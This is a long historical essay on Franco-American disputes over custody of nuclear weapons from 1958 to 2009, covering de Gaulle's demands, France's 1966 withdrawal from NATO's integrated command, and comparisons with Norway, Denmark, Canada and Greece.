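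The American secretary of state, Christian Herter, criticised the speech in a *Memorandum From Secretary of State Herter to President Eisenhower*, writing that de Gaulle had apparently failed to understand how weapons and warfare had developed since 1945. He also passed on a remark by General Valluy, the French officer who commanded NATO's forces in central Europe, that his headquarters still practised integration every day. Herter had a reasonable military point, since NATO could hardly have fought a modern war with several separate national plans. But he did not answer de Gaulle's main claim, which was about why citizens and soldiers obey a government.

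### Dulles's offer and de Gaulle's terms

The bargaining began on 5 July 1958, when Dulles visited de Gaulle in Paris. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1958), Dulles offered to train French forces to use American nuclear weapons and to help adapt French equipment to deliver them. Because he knew the French might doubt that an American president would act, he also proposed exploring arrangements for NATO to use the weapons immediately after a major attack, under plans made in advance, without waiting for a political decision in Washington.

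De Gaulle said he did not reject American weapons, and that accepting them would save money. But the proposal had "little interest" for him if the order to use them had to come from the United States or NATO's commander. France would then have the disadvantages of nuclear weapons on its soil without any role in their use. He wanted France to control the custody and use of all nuclear weapons in France, including the warheads for American forces, with the Americans taking part in that control. He also wanted France to have the same responsibility for NATO's nuclear weapons in West Germany, where it still had some rights as an occupying power.

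That evening Matthew Looram, a State Department official, asked the head of the French foreign office, Louis Joxe, whether de Gaulle had really meant this. Joxe confirmed it, according to Looram's *Memorandum of Conversation*, though he preferred the phrase "primary responsibility". Looram pointed out that American law prohibited transferring nuclear weapons to another country, so on these terms there could be none in France. Joxe understood, but thought they could probably settle the matter if de Gaulle felt that France had a significant part in world strategy.

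Dulles's offer dealt with only half of de Gaulle's problem. A plan for automatic use would reassure an ally that feared American hesitation, but it would not help one that feared the United States might start a nuclear war without consulting it, and might even make that danger worse. De Gaulle stressed this second fear in his *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Eisenhower* of 25 May 1959. If France and the United States were not allies, he wrote, the Americans would be entitled to decide alone. But the alliance tied them so closely that any nuclear war begun by or against the United States would expose France to "total and immediate destruction". France, he argued, could not entirely entrust its life or death to another state, however friendly.

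### The proposal for three-power direction

On 17 September 1958 de Gaulle told Eisenhower and Macmillan what role he wanted for France. *Lettre et mémorandum du général de Gaulle au général Eisenhower* (1958), the French text, complains that the allies shared the risks but not the decisions, as recent crises in the Middle East and the Taiwan Strait had shown. It adds that NATO covered only the North Atlantic, while France had responsibilities in Africa, the Indian Ocean and the Pacific, and that the American nuclear monopoly, which might once have justified leaving the decisions to Washington, had ended.

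De Gaulle proposed a new organisation in which the United States, Britain and France would take joint decisions on political questions affecting world security. It would also draw up and, if necessary, carry out strategic plans, particularly for using nuclear weapons. Regional commands for the Arctic, the Atlantic, the Pacific and the Indian Ocean would come under it. France would not develop its participation in NATO any further without such an organisation, and de Gaulle was prepared to invoke the North Atlantic Treaty's revision clause.

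A joint decision among three governments would have given France a veto over American nuclear weapons everywhere. Italy obtained far less in 1962, when it got the right to consent to the use of American weapons on Italian territory. Dulles had already warned in July that the smaller allies would resent a formal group of great powers, though he had no objection to informal influence. The 1959 *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Dillon to President Eisenhower* stated that the administration was unwilling or unable to meet the French demands fully. It had tried to satisfy de Gaulle with a series of three-power talks in Washington.

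It is unclear whether de Gaulle expected the Americans to accept his proposal. Pierre Messmer, who became his armed forces minister in 1960, said many years later in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that de Gaulle could not have believed they would accept a French veto, and that their refusal gave him a pretext to build an independent force. But French diplomats told the Americans at the time that a deal was possible. In a *Memorandum of Conversation* of August 1959, Burgess recorded the view of France's representative at NATO, Pierre de Leusse, that everything else would be settled if France could take part in decisions on using the weapons. De Leusse emphasised that France was not asking for secrets about making them.

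The diplomats may have been hopeful, and Messmer was not yet in the government in 1958. Both accounts could be partly right, because France was deciding separately whether to build its own bomb and whether to host American weapons. De Gaulle told Dulles in July 1958 that France would have atomic bombs in any case, so no American offer could have stopped France from building them. But France might have let the Americans store their own weapons there if they had been willing to share control of them.

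### The aircraft that had to leave

De Gaulle acted on his threat in 1959. In March he withdrew the French Mediterranean fleet from NATO command, according to CVCE's *France and NATO*. He also refused launching pads for American intermediate-range missiles, the type Britain and Italy had accepted. In May he wrote to Eisenhower with stiffer terms for storage than he had given Dulles. He said he could not consent to nuclear weapons on French territory unless France had "complete and permanent control over them", at least until the three powers had agreed on their use.

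This affected American forces at once, because their fighter-bombers in France needed nuclear bombs nearby to carry out their mission. On 11 June Norstad told the North Atlantic Council that he planned to move nine American squadrons out of the country. The French representative replied, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, that France would not grant storage rights until it was satisfied with its part in worldwide strategic planning. On 8 July the United States announced the move, which CVCE says involved 200 aircraft.

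Time reported that the American senator Henry Jackson called the French position blackmail. The French, for their part, objected to an American law that allowed the government to share weapons secrets only with allies that had already shown they could make nuclear weapons, which at that point meant Britain. They wanted to know why Congress could not change it. De Gaulle complained to Eisenhower that France had to rediscover the secrets "at tremendous cost", but he only expressed regret about this, and his demands were about the use of the weapons.

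A popular story gives a more personal reason for the refusal. De Gaulle supposedly asked Norstad where the American nuclear weapons in France were, and Norstad declined to tell him. The story is best treated as an anecdote, because de Gaulle mentioned no such incident in his letter of May 1959, where it would have helped his case, and he told Dulles in July 1958 that Norstad had made a very good impression on him. The WGBH interview contains two other exchanges between the men, recalled from memory, but neither is about storage. In one, de Gaulle got Norstad to agree that there was no immediate Soviet threat to western Europe, and concluded that he could put French morale first.

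### American warheads for French troops in Germany

While de Gaulle was refusing American nuclear weapons in France, his government accepted them for French troops in West Germany. In June 1959 the United States offered nuclear-capable weapons to certain French forces there that were committed to NATO, on the condition that the warheads would come from the NATO atomic stockpile in Germany, under American custody. France accepted, and the two governments signed the agreement in Paris on 6 September 1960, seven months after the first French nuclear test.

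The *Memorandum From Secretary of State Herter to President Eisenhower* explains the apparent contradiction. Even with the agreement, France still opposed a stockpile on its own soil for either country's forces. The French apparently justified the agreement on the grounds that they insisted on control only over nuclear weapons in France. Herter suggested that France did not want to give up these weapons systems, which it had been planning for some time to supply to its forces. He also suggested that the French may have wanted a nuclear capability because the West Germans already had one under the same arrangements.

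Herter was guessing at the motives, but the agreement shows fairly clearly how far the French principle went. It fits the claim about sovereignty, because the warheads were outside France, but it is much harder to reconcile with the argument about life and death. A nuclear war that the Americans started from a base in Bavaria would endanger France as much as one they started from Lorraine. French gunners in Germany could also fire their nuclear rounds only when an American president released them. De Gaulle had seen this problem in July 1958, when he asked for French responsibility over the weapons in Germany as well, but he settled for less two years later.

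Herter understood France's motives in Germany to be much like those of the host countries. France put up with American custody to get the weapons, but refused it where it would have affected French territory and where France expected to have its own bomb soon.

### Polaris for Britain, and an offer to France

The United States made France a much better offer at the end of 1962. Kennedy and Macmillan met in Nassau from 18 to 21 December (American Presidency Project, *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*). The Americans were abandoning Skybolt, an air-launched missile Britain had been counting on for its bombers, and Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles instead, which Britain would fit with its own warheads.

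Under the main terms in Hansard (1963), Britain would build the submarines, assign them to NATO and use them to defend the western alliance, except where the British government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake. The Spectator (1962) predicted that this would break down in practice. If Washington judged what those interests were, Britain had given up its independent deterrent, and if London did, the NATO assignment did little to reduce national forces. The agreed text gave the judgement to London. The warheads were also British, so no American custodian guarded them.

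Kennedy offered France Polaris on similar terms. On 29 December he explained the idea to the French ambassador, Hervé Alphand, at Palm Beach. Alphand reported in *Lettre de Hervé Alphand à Maurice Couve de Murville* (1962) that Kennedy wanted to help Britain and France acquire effective nuclear forces, which they could use for the alliance, or individually if their supreme interests were at stake.

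The offer was worth less to France than to Britain, because France had no warhead that would fit the missile. Time's *The Cautious Amorist* put existing French warheads at 1,543 pounds, about twice what a Polaris could carry. France would almost certainly need American help to make smaller ones, which would require drastic changes in American law. Kennedy said it was hard to predict if and when French industry could produce a suitable thermonuclear warhead, according to the English text of Alphand's letter published by CVCE (2001).

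De Gaulle turned the offer down at a press conference on 14 January 1963, where he also rejected the planned multilateral force and Britain's application to join the European Economic Community (Steininger 1996, *Grossbritannien und de Gaulle*). Messmer remembered that de Gaulle did not hesitate. According to Messmer, the American proposals came with political and technical constraints, and de Gaulle believed that a force without technical independence would lose much of its value. Messmer said Britain's force was politically independent, since London could decide to use it, but not technically independent, since it relied on American missiles.

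By 1963, de Gaulle was refusing terms far looser than American custody. His position had hardened since his 1959 speech, when he had been willing to buy nuclear weapons as long as France owned them. But France did not apply it consistently. In July 1962 Messmer himself had asked McNamara for tanker aircraft to refuel the Mirage IV in flight, and the United States sold France twelve. So de Gaulle may have objected mainly to the link with NATO, or to buying the central part of his deterrent from the United States, while accepting American help with supporting equipment.

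### Damage greater than the prize

De Gaulle did not expect to match the Soviet arsenal. He reasoned that the Soviets would leave France alone if the damage they would suffer outweighed what they could gain by attacking. French writers described this as the ability to tear an arm off the aggressor. On this reasoning, a medium-sized country could deter a superpower, but only if its bombers could survive a first strike and reach their targets. The Soviets also had to believe that a French president would order the attack, knowing that they could wipe out France in return.

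American officials doubted all of this. At a NATO meeting in Athens in May 1962, McNamara argued that independent nuclear forces were inefficient, dangerous and not credible. Messmer recalled that he was the only minister to object in the formal session. He conceded that weak forces had real disadvantages but said France's would become strong. That month Bundy told Kennedy that the planned French force could only be "a danger to all", including the French.

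Some Frenchmen agreed with the Americans. In July 1959 Francis Perrin, one of the two heads of the French atomic energy commission, warned de Gaulle that a small number of weapons could create "a dangerous illusion of force and independence". He wrote that France could not use them in minor wars, and that using them first in a major war would be national suicide. François Mitterrand, then in opposition, mocked the force in parliament as a *bombinette*, a toy bomb.

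Pelopidas and Philippe's technical findings support the sceptics for the 1960s. An April 1959 note by the air force chief of staff assumed a joint attack with the Americans and British on twenty Soviet cities, in which forty French bombers would be enough to destroy two. To attack alone, France would need at least 316 bombers, but it eventually deployed 36, with forty bombs. Those bombers could not have reached Moscow, about 1,650 miles from northern France, because after refuelling some 300 miles out they would have had fuel for at most another 860.

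The bombs were also too small for what de Gaulle had in mind. In 1962 and 1963 he spoke of being able to kill a quarter or half of the Russian population, or as many Russians as there were Frenchmen. Pelopidas and Philippe put this at 30 to 60 million people, and estimate that each French bomb would have killed between 40,000 and 130,000 people in a large city. Even if all forty had reached separate cities and each had killed 130,000 people, the total would have been about 5.2 million.

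That total might still have exceeded the value of France to the Soviet Union, and Gallois sensibly argued that retaliation did not have to be certain. An aggressor need only think that France might retaliate. But Gallois accepted that the force had to survive a first strike, and in 1963 he privately told an American intelligence source that the Mirage IV force was already obsolete. Pelopidas and Philippe conclude that France had no credible deterrent until 1974 at the earliest, when its third missile submarine had entered service. De Gaulle himself had told Dulles in 1958 that France might need 25 years to acquire a significant nuclear potential.

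In private, the French had another use for a small nuclear force. Alphand wrote to Couve de Murville in May 1962 that its main purpose was to trigger the use of American nuclear weapons without consulting the Americans. In 1963 de Gaulle told one of his ministers that the alliance did not oblige the United States to fight at France's side right away, and that the French force was "the starter". If France struck Soviet cities, the United States might be unable to stay out of the war that followed. Even a weak force would then be useful, but it would not be independent, because it would rely on the American arsenal. This also strengthens Bundy's remark, since de Gaulle was preparing to do to the Americans what he had complained they could do to France, which was to drag an ally into a nuclear war without asking.

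### Waste, and the German example

Washington also objected to small nuclear forces even if they worked. Dulles had told de Gaulle that it would be wasteful for one NATO country after another to start a nuclear programme. Couve de Murville addressed this objection in a later conversation with an American president, recorded in U.S. State Department papers. He said he understood that the United States already had more than enough weapons to deter the Soviet Union, but that France had to look to its own future and had as good a case for nuclear weapons as Britain. This is a weak answer to the charge of waste, but a fair one if one doubts that American weapons will always be available to defend France.

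Kennedy raised the harder objection in 1961, when he asked de Gaulle why the West Germans should trust a French guarantee if France could not trust an American one. De Gaulle answered that the Rhine was much narrower than the Atlantic, so France might feel more closely tied to the defence of Germany than the United States felt to the defence of France. Geography supported his argument, but he had just said that France too would use nuclear weapons only if its own territory was directly threatened.

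De Gaulle's principle that no state can leave its life or death to another was evidently meant for France and a few other great powers. He did not want the Germans to conclude from it that they needed their own nuclear weapons. When Kennedy assumed that he favoured such weapons for every national defence, de Gaulle interrupted to say that Germany was legally barred from having them and that a German bomb would do far more harm than good. He thought the smaller allies counted for very little. Time's *The Razor's Edge* noted that the French warned that the multilateral force would start Germany toward becoming a nuclear power, but had no answer when asked how to keep Germany from wanting what France had.

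Alphand raised the same objection with Kennedy at Palm Beach. He doubted that the Nassau arrangements could stop other Europeans, starting with the Germans, from eventually wanting their own bomb. Kennedy thought the three nuclear powers could prevent this by offering similar agreements.

Badalassi and Gloriant's *France, Germany, and Nuclear Deterrence* describes how American officials feared that the mere existence of the French force would create irresistible pressure in West Germany for a bomb. West Germany never built one. Andreas Lutsch, a historian in the volume, argues that the French example had little effect because West German leaders understood how dangerous any nuclear project would be without American approval.

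## France's 1966 withdrawal, and what it lost and kept

In March 1966 de Gaulle withdrew France from NATO's integrated command and told the allies to take their forces and headquarters off French territory. France stayed in the alliance as a party to the North Atlantic Treaty, with its promise of mutual defence, and kept its seat in the North Atlantic Council. No other ally went so far in refusing American terms, so the French case is the best guide to what an ally lost by refusing them.

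### The letter to Johnson

On 7 March, in *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Johnson*, de Gaulle wrote that the permanent presence of allied forces and their constant use of French airspace impaired French sovereignty. France would therefore take back full control of its territory, leave the integrated commands and stop placing its forces at NATO's disposal. He acknowledged the "essential role" of the United States in Western security and promised that France would still fight beside any ally that suffered an unprovoked attack, unless East-West relations changed fundamentally within three years.

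Four days later the French Government (1966) sent the other fourteen members a fuller explanation. It argued that the threat to Europe was less immediate than in 1949, that European economies had recovered, and that international crises now centred on Asia. It added that a nuclear balance with the Soviet Union had replaced the American monopoly, and that France was acquiring atomic weapons, "the very nature of which precludes her integration".

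The last reason connects the withdrawal to the earlier quarrel over custody. A government that insists on deciding alone when to use nuclear weapons also has reason to keep its other forces out of foreign command, since a foreign commander could involve them in a war that ends in nuclear use. Britain, however, combined national control with NATO command by assigning its nuclear forces to NATO with a right to take them back.

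In *La France et l'OTAN*, the historian Maurice Vaïsse (2009) adds that de Gaulle feared integration would pull France into other countries' wars, such as the one in Vietnam. Vaïsse sees the 1966 withdrawal as the end of a process that began with the Mediterranean fleet in 1959 and continued with the Atlantic naval forces in 1963.

The U.S. Government (1966) complained in April that France had acted alone despite repeated invitations to propose changes to the treaty or the organisation. France had already argued in its March explanation that negotiation was bound to fail because every partner wanted to keep or strengthen the existing arrangements. It had some grounds for this, since de Gaulle's 1958 proposal for three-power direction had led only to inconclusive talks.

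President Johnson decided not to fight over the withdrawal. John Leddy, an American official, recalled in Prospect that the president's advisers drafted a reply meant to turn western Europeans against de Gaulle, and that Johnson rewrote it in much milder terms. According to the Office of the Historian, Johnson saw nothing to gain from debating the French and wanted to rebuild the alliance outside France as quickly as possible.

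### A year to move out

France set a deadline of 1 April 1967. Assistant Secretary of Defense Robert Ellsworth told the Senate Committee on Finance that the United States had 32,000 military and civilian staff and 38,000 dependants in France when the move began (*Settlement for "FRELOC" Debt*, 1975). The staff worked at 186 installations and had some 820,000 tons of equipment and supplies, most of which went to West Germany and Britain. NATO's military headquarters reopened at Casteau, in Belgium, on 31 March 1967. The Council moved to Brussels, although France had said it could stay in Paris, according to CVCE's *Political consultations on defence after France's withdrawal from NATO's integrated command*.

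The move hurt some French people. CVCE cites an estimate that nearly 50,000 earned their living directly or indirectly from the allied presence. But France kept whatever the allies could not carry away, including airfields, depots and pipelines. NATO had invested $773.5 million in installations in France, and the US Defense Department had spent another $550.2 million.

Washington argued that France had no right to end the base agreements on its own, because most of them were to last as long as the treaty. In January 1969 it claimed $276 million for the lost use of its facilities and $102 million for the cost of moving, or $378 million in total. France showed little interest for years, then settled in December 1974 for $100 million, a little over a quarter of the American claim. NATO's separate claim was still open.

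### One hundred warheads leave in five days

The Americans acted faster over nuclear weapons. Under the 1960 agreement, French troops in West Germany had trained to use American warheads that stayed in American custody. In April the U.S. government warned France that the agreement would lapse by its own terms once the troops left their NATO assignment. In May American officials told reporters that they would supply nuclear weapons only to forces that met a NATO obligation (The Press, *Nuclear Weapons*, 1966).

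France tried to keep its access to American nuclear weapons. On 6 June the French ambassador, Charles Lucet, told George Ball, the acting secretary of state, that France was ready to let American forces use its ports, transport and air bases in a war that both countries were fighting. In return, it wanted to discuss giving French forces tactical nuclear weapons in wartime "under the conditions which have existed up to now". According to the U.S. Department of State's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to Secretary of State Rusk*, Ball replied that they would first have to agree on the terms under which French troops stayed in Germany. Lucet said his instructions were not limited to those troops. Ball pointed out that France had never permitted American warheads on French soil, and Lucet, apparently confused, said he would ask Paris for clarification.

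Three months after announcing that it would recover its full sovereignty, the French government was still asking for weapons that only an American president could release. It now wanted them without taking part in NATO's integrated command, but the Americans made taking part a condition of having them.

In July 1966 the Americans removed 100 warheads, for Honest John rockets and Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missiles, from six sites, according to *576th US Army Artillery Group*, a page on the hobby site USArmyGermany that reprints part of a US Army history. The American commander had planned either to evacuate the weapons immediately or to end American support and leave them in place, and he chose to evacuate them. The US ambassador notified the French government on 30 June. The American detachments started work the next day and finished by 5 July, with the full support of the French units.

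Coded locks played no part in this, because American soldiers already held the warheads and the French did not want to seize them. France had begun developing its own tactical nuclear weapon, Pluton, before the Americans left, according to Theatrum Belli's *Le nucléaire dans l'armée de Terre*, but its army did not receive it until the 1970s.

### Cooperation without integration

Couve de Murville and Willy Brandt, the French and West German foreign ministers, agreed in December 1966 that about 60,000 French troops would stay in West Germany. In August 1967, General Charles Ailleret, the head of the French armed forces staff, and General Lemnitzer, by then NATO's commander in Europe, agreed in an exchange of letters how these troops would fight alongside NATO. This is known as the Ailleret–Lemnitzer agreement.

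In a war, NATO's commander in central Europe could take operational control of French forces in Germany and direct them in battle, but only if the French president consented. Vaïsse stresses that the troops would remain under national command and act strictly on their government's orders. CVCE also states that the agreement was meant to secure American nuclear support for these troops if the war became nuclear. If so, France recovered part of what it had lost in July 1966, although its own gunners would no longer fire the weapons. In 1974 a further agreement between Generals Valentin and Ferber extended the planning from one French corps to the whole First Army.

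| | Before the withdrawal | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty guarantee | Yes | Yes |
| American warheads for French troops | 100, in West Germany | None |
| French troops in West Germany | Assigned to NATO | National command, with wartime cooperation by consent |
| Nuclear planning | Declined a place on McNamara's committee in 1965 | No seat in the Nuclear Planning Group |
| Allied bases and headquarters in France | Yes | No |
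| NATO's air-warning network | Member | Member |
| Allied military flights over France | Habitual | By annual permission |
| Fuel pipeline from the Atlantic to Germany | Open to the allies | Open to the allies |

France lost its seat in nuclear planning partly by choice, because it had refused to join McNamara's committee before it left the integrated command. It also lost influence over NATO's strategy. The Americans wanted to meet an attack with conventional forces for as long as possible, while de Gaulle thought nuclear weapons should be used at once. France's withdrawal allowed the other members to adopt the American strategy in December 1967. Vaïsse concludes that de Gaulle withdrew France from military integration but did not transform the alliance, which came out of the crisis stronger and more firmly under American leadership.

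### Whether others paid for French independence

Johnson replied to de Gaulle's letter the day he received it, writing that the French action raised "grave questions" about the relationship between the alliance's responsibilities and its benefits. Senator Harry Byrd was blunter at the 1975 hearing, saying that France had quit the partnership but continued to receive benefits from what its former partner had built.

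Geography makes this objection hard to dismiss. A Soviet army heading for France would first have had to fight the American, British and German forces in West Germany. Those forces could not defend West Germany without also shielding France, so Washington could not practically withdraw that protection as punishment. It could take back only what it supplied to France separately, such as the warheads. De Gaulle could therefore be fairly confident that France would still be defended if it left the integrated command. A country in West Germany's position could not have counted on the same protection after leaving.

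France contributed something in return. Besides the 60,000 troops in Germany, it still spent over 4 percent of its national product on defence in 1967, and it paid for its nuclear force itself. This answers the charge that France did not pay for its defence, but it does not fully answer the American complaint that the French nuclear force took money the alliance needed for conventional troops.

The French also argue that their nuclear force helped protect their allies too. The Robert Schuman Foundation says French deterrence has always had a European dimension, and cites Prime Minister Georges Pompidou's remarks in 1966 as evidence. France's present offer to help protect its neighbours takes this idea further. In June 1974 the allies partly agreed, declaring that the British and French forces strengthened the alliance's deterrence. The reasoning is that an attacker who expects the United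 States to hesitate must still worry about Britain and France.

That argument was weak in 1966 and became stronger as the French force grew. Pelopidas and Philippe find that France had no credible deterrent of its own before 1974. France could decide for itself whether to fight, but it could not have defended itself alone. For at least eight years after the withdrawal, de Gaulle and his successor relied mainly on American protection, whose reliability de Gaulle had questioned.

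### Secret help from Washington

France's nuclear force was also less independent than the French public knew. In 1989 Richard Ullman, a Princeton political scientist, revealed that the United States had secretly helped the force in the 1970s, and argued that this help had almost certainly broken American law. The George H. W. Bush administration confirmed that the United States had shared some nuclear weapons information since 1972 but denied breaking the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*.

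Documents that the researcher William Burr published in 2011 date the start of US-French nuclear cooperation earlier. According to a summary posted by Det danske Fredsakademi, a Danish peace academy, the French armaments ministry asked the Pentagon for help with ballistic missiles in December 1969, and Presidents Nixon and Pompidou tacitly agreed in February 1970 that nuclear cooperation was possible. A year later, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *French Nuclear History*, Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger recommended limited help with missiles and advanced computers.

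American law barred officials from helping directly with French warheads, so they used what they called negative guidance. The French described their work, and the Americans indicated whether it was on the right track. History News Network compares this to the game of twenty questions.

Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, writes in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* that American policy changed because Nixon concluded he could not stop the French programme and might as well have a stake in it. Helping would strengthen the West against the Soviet Union, teach Washington more about the French force and keep France in the Western camp.

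In June 1973 Nixon told Pompidou that the help came without any "political price". But in March 1974 the Pentagon planned to hold back new projects and slow down existing ones in response to France's position at an energy conference in Washington, according to American papers summarised in the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*. In February 1975 Kissinger said that the United States should "dribble this out" to look forthcoming but "maintain control and leverage". That August the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, complained to President Ford that the missile talks were moving very slowly, and Kissinger agreed that there was footdragging.

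Tertrais nevertheless argues that France remained more independent than Britain in technology, industry and operations. As far as is publicly known, he writes, the United States never gave France a warhead design or anything similar that it could not have developed alone. The comparison seems fair, since Britain bought its missiles from the United States. But de Gaulle had turned down Polaris for the sake of technical independence, and the French force of the 1970s fell somewhat short of that.

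The American leverage was also much weaker than custody. Custody allowed the United States to disarm French nuclear units in Germany in five days in July 1966. In 1974 the United States could delay improvements to French missiles, but it could not take back what French engineers had already learned. Nothing in these papers suggests that it could have stopped France from firing the missiles.

### The return in 2009

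No French president reversed de Gaulle's decision for 43 years. François Mitterrand had voted to censure the government over it in 1966, yet he left it in place when he became president. Jacques Chirac came closer to reversing it, bringing France back into NATO's Military Committee in December 1995 and offering to go further if a European officer could take over the alliance's southern command. The Americans refused to put their Mediterranean fleet under a European, and in 1997 France announced it would stay out of the integrated command.

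Nicolas Sarkozy completed the return in April 2009. By then French troops were serving under NATO in Kosovo and Afghanistan, and France was among the five largest contributors of soldiers and money. Sarkozy argued that France could not risk its soldiers' lives without taking part in the planning. Italian and West German politicians had made a similar argument for influence in the 1960s. Rejoining also demanded less of France than it would have in 1966, because members could now choose which operations to join, and most American troops had left Europe.

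France rejoined NATO's common military bodies except the Nuclear Planning Group, as Le Rubicon's *L'OTAN et nous* (2024) notes. The group deals with policy and planning, so a seat there would not have let anyone else fire French weapons or stop France from firing them. But successive French governments have chosen to give up a say in NATO's nuclear plans rather than discuss their own weapons in an allied forum.

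## Whether protection depended on hosting the weapons

Norway and Denmark kept American nuclear weapons off their mainland in peacetime and stayed in NATO. France was still covered by the North Atlantic Treaty's defence guarantee after it lost its American warheads in 1966. If an ally could have American protection without storing American weapons, the wish for protection cannot by itself explain why so many allies stored them. But an ally that refused the weapons may have been safe only because its neighbours had accepted them.

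### Norway and Denmark

Norway's land border with the Soviet Union was about 150 kilometres from the Northern Fleet's bases around Murmansk. Norway nevertheless turned down American nuclear weapons in the late 1950s, and in 1961 it formally denied NATO the right to store warheads on its territory, according to *Nuclear Receptivity on the Frontline* (Lee, 2023), which compares Norway with South Korea. The ban applied only in peacetime. Under an October 1952 arrangement, American bombers and their escorts could use two Norwegian airfields in a war.

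Norway gave up a nuclear role for its own forces and lost some American goodwill by refusing. In December 1957 its prime minister, Einar Gerhardsen, announced the refusal and asked the alliance to reconsider putting missiles in Europe at all. Officials in Washington worried that Norway was on its way out of NATO. Norway and Denmark soon dropped their request for a delay and endorsed the missile plan in general terms, so they did not stop other allies from hosting missiles.

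American complaints continued for three decades. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane flying to the Norwegian base at Bodø, and Norway banned further such flights from its territory. Some American politicians did not understand why an ally would protest. President Eisenhower explained that Norway was militarily weak and very close to the Soviet Union. In 1986 Norway refused to let a nuclear-capable American F-111 land at one of its airfields. Two years later an American presidential commission warned that Norwegian restrictions would limit how quickly the allies could bring forces to defend the north.

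Lee records many such complaints, but no American threat to leave Norway undefended. The commission did identify a real risk, because help from far away may come too late. But that risk came mostly from a separate Norwegian policy against basing allied troops there permanently. Norway could have admitted the troops and still refused the warheads.

Norway also earned its protection in other ways. It monitored Soviet submarines, air defences and nuclear tests for the alliance, and it operated a radio navigation system that supplied data to American Polaris submarines. The United States therefore had good reasons to defend Norway even without any warheads there. An ally could evidently make itself valuable without hosting weapons.

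Denmark often followed Norway's lead. When Eisenhower was NATO's commander in 1952, he found the Danes waiting anxiously to see what Norway would decide about foreign air units. Denmark also refused nuclear weapons in peacetime, at least in Denmark itself, but the United States secretly kept some for a time in Greenland, a Danish territory. Denmark gave up a nuclear role for its forces, yet it kept the treaty guarantee and sat on McNamara's committee on nuclear consultation. Denmark is a less clear example of refusal than Norway because American forces could use Greenland, which may have mattered more to them than storage sites in Jutland.

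### Canada and Greece

Canada accepted American warheads only after a dispute over them had brought down a government. John Diefenbaker's Conservatives had ordered Bomarc anti-aircraft missiles, which needed nuclear warheads, but could not agree on whether to accept the warheads. They lost a confidence vote in February 1963. Lester Pearson, who nine years earlier had wanted consultation before any nuclear war, argued that Canada should honour its commitments. He won the election that April and accepted the warheads.

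Canada did not need the warheads to be sure of American protection. Soviet bombers would have crossed Canada on their way to the United States, so nuclear air defences in Canada protected American cities as much as Canadian ones. The United States could not have left Canada undefended without exposing itself. The last of the weapons, which armed Canada's interceptor aircraft, left in 1984. Canada stayed in NATO and in the joint North American air defence command, and the American commitment did not change.

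Greece stopped hosting in 2001, a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its treaty guarantee also stayed the same, but nothing has tested it since, and Greek governments by then worried more about Turkey, a fellow ally, than about Russia. Greece may also have kept its nuclear role after the weapons left. In his 2021 dissertation, Bell assumes that Greece still takes part in nuclear sharing, along with the five countries that host the bombs.

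Canada is the more useful of these two cases because it stopped hosting while the Soviet Union was still a threat. But Canada borders the United States, so it had less to fear from abandonment than any ally in Europe, and its experience is weak evidence of what West Germany could have risked.

All four countries also benefited from weapons stored elsewhere. When the first deployments began in 1954, Desmaele points out, the United States had no intercontinental missiles, and its bombers couldn't reach the Soviet Union from home. It therefore needed bases in allied countries closer to the Soviet Union. By the end of the 1950s, long-range missiles were reducing that need. Today, Desmaele reports, many in Washington believe that a president who decided to use nuclear weapons in a European war would prefer a missile to the bombs in Europe, because sending aircraft is riskier. In the early years,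 then, the alliance probably did depend on some members hosting weapons. But it didn't depend on any particular small member, so one ally could refuse safely as long as enough others accepted.

### Exposure to attack

Lee's theory tries to explain which allies could refuse to host their protector's nuclear weapons. Lee argues that a state's willingness to host them, which he calls "nuclear receptivity", rises with its exposure to attack. A sheltered ally can leave hosting to others, and hosting the weapons itself would mainly add the danger of becoming a target or of being drawn early into a nuclear war. An exposed ally has no other ally between it and the enemy that could host them instead.

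Lee measures an ally's exposure partly by dividing the distance from its capital to Moscow (or Beijing) by the distance to Washington, so a low ratio means the adversary is relatively close. Lee also considers barriers such as seas, harsh winters and buffer states, and whether the ally lay directly on the expected main line of attack. Lee judged each ally's willingness from the historical record, classing it as "enthusiastic" if it wanted the weapons, "tolerant" if it bargained over them without taking a public stand, and "allergic" if it rejected them.

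| Ally | Distance ratio | On the main line of attack | Lee's rating | Hosted in the Cold War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 0.21 | Yes | Enthusiastic | Yes |
| Denmark | 0.24 | No | Allergic | Only in Greenland |
| Norway | 0.26 | No | Allergic | No |
| Greece | 0.27 | Yes | Enthusiastic | Yes |
| West Germany | 0.33 | Yes | Enthusiastic | Yes |
| Luxembourg | 0.35 | No | Allergic | No |
| Belgium | 0.36 | No | Tolerant | Yes |
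| France | 0.40 | No | Tolerant | No |
| United Kingdom | 0.42 | No | Enthusiastic | Yes |
| Canada | 9.75 | Partly | Allergic, then tolerant | Yes |

Distance alone explains little, as Lee acknowledges, since Norway and Denmark had lower ratios than West Germany. Whether an ally lay on the line of attack explains more. Of the 21 American allies around the world that Lee rates, all five squarely on that line were enthusiastic, compared with only Britain among the fourteen off it. But the line of attack doesn't distinguish tolerant allies from allergic ones. Belgium hosted weapons and Luxembourg did not, although they are neighbours with almost identical scores.

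South Korea is Lee's best evidence. It hosted American nuclear weapons from 1958, and its government had welcomed the plan even though it had to agree, reluctantly, to give up two army divisions. In 1969 its president offered the United States the island of Jeju as a base and said that nuclear weapons would have to go there. Unlike NATO allies, South Korea got no share in the weapons or even basic information about them, although it asked for nuclear training for its army. Access to the weapons and influence over them therefore cannot explain much of its enthusiasm. Seoul had fallen within three days in 1950, and the country's leaders seem to have wanted the protection. They also wanted American troops to stay, so it is hard to say how much they valued the warheads themselves.

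France is harder for the theory to explain. It had about the same score as Belgium and the Netherlands, with allies between it and the Soviet army, but they hosted American nuclear weapons and France refused. Lee's argument can explain why France was free to refuse, and even why it accepted warheads for its troops in West Germany while keeping them out of France. But an ally that refused because it feared becoming a target would have refused on any terms, and de Gaulle was willing to have American nuclear weapons in France if France controlled them. He objected to the terms of control, which geography does not explain.

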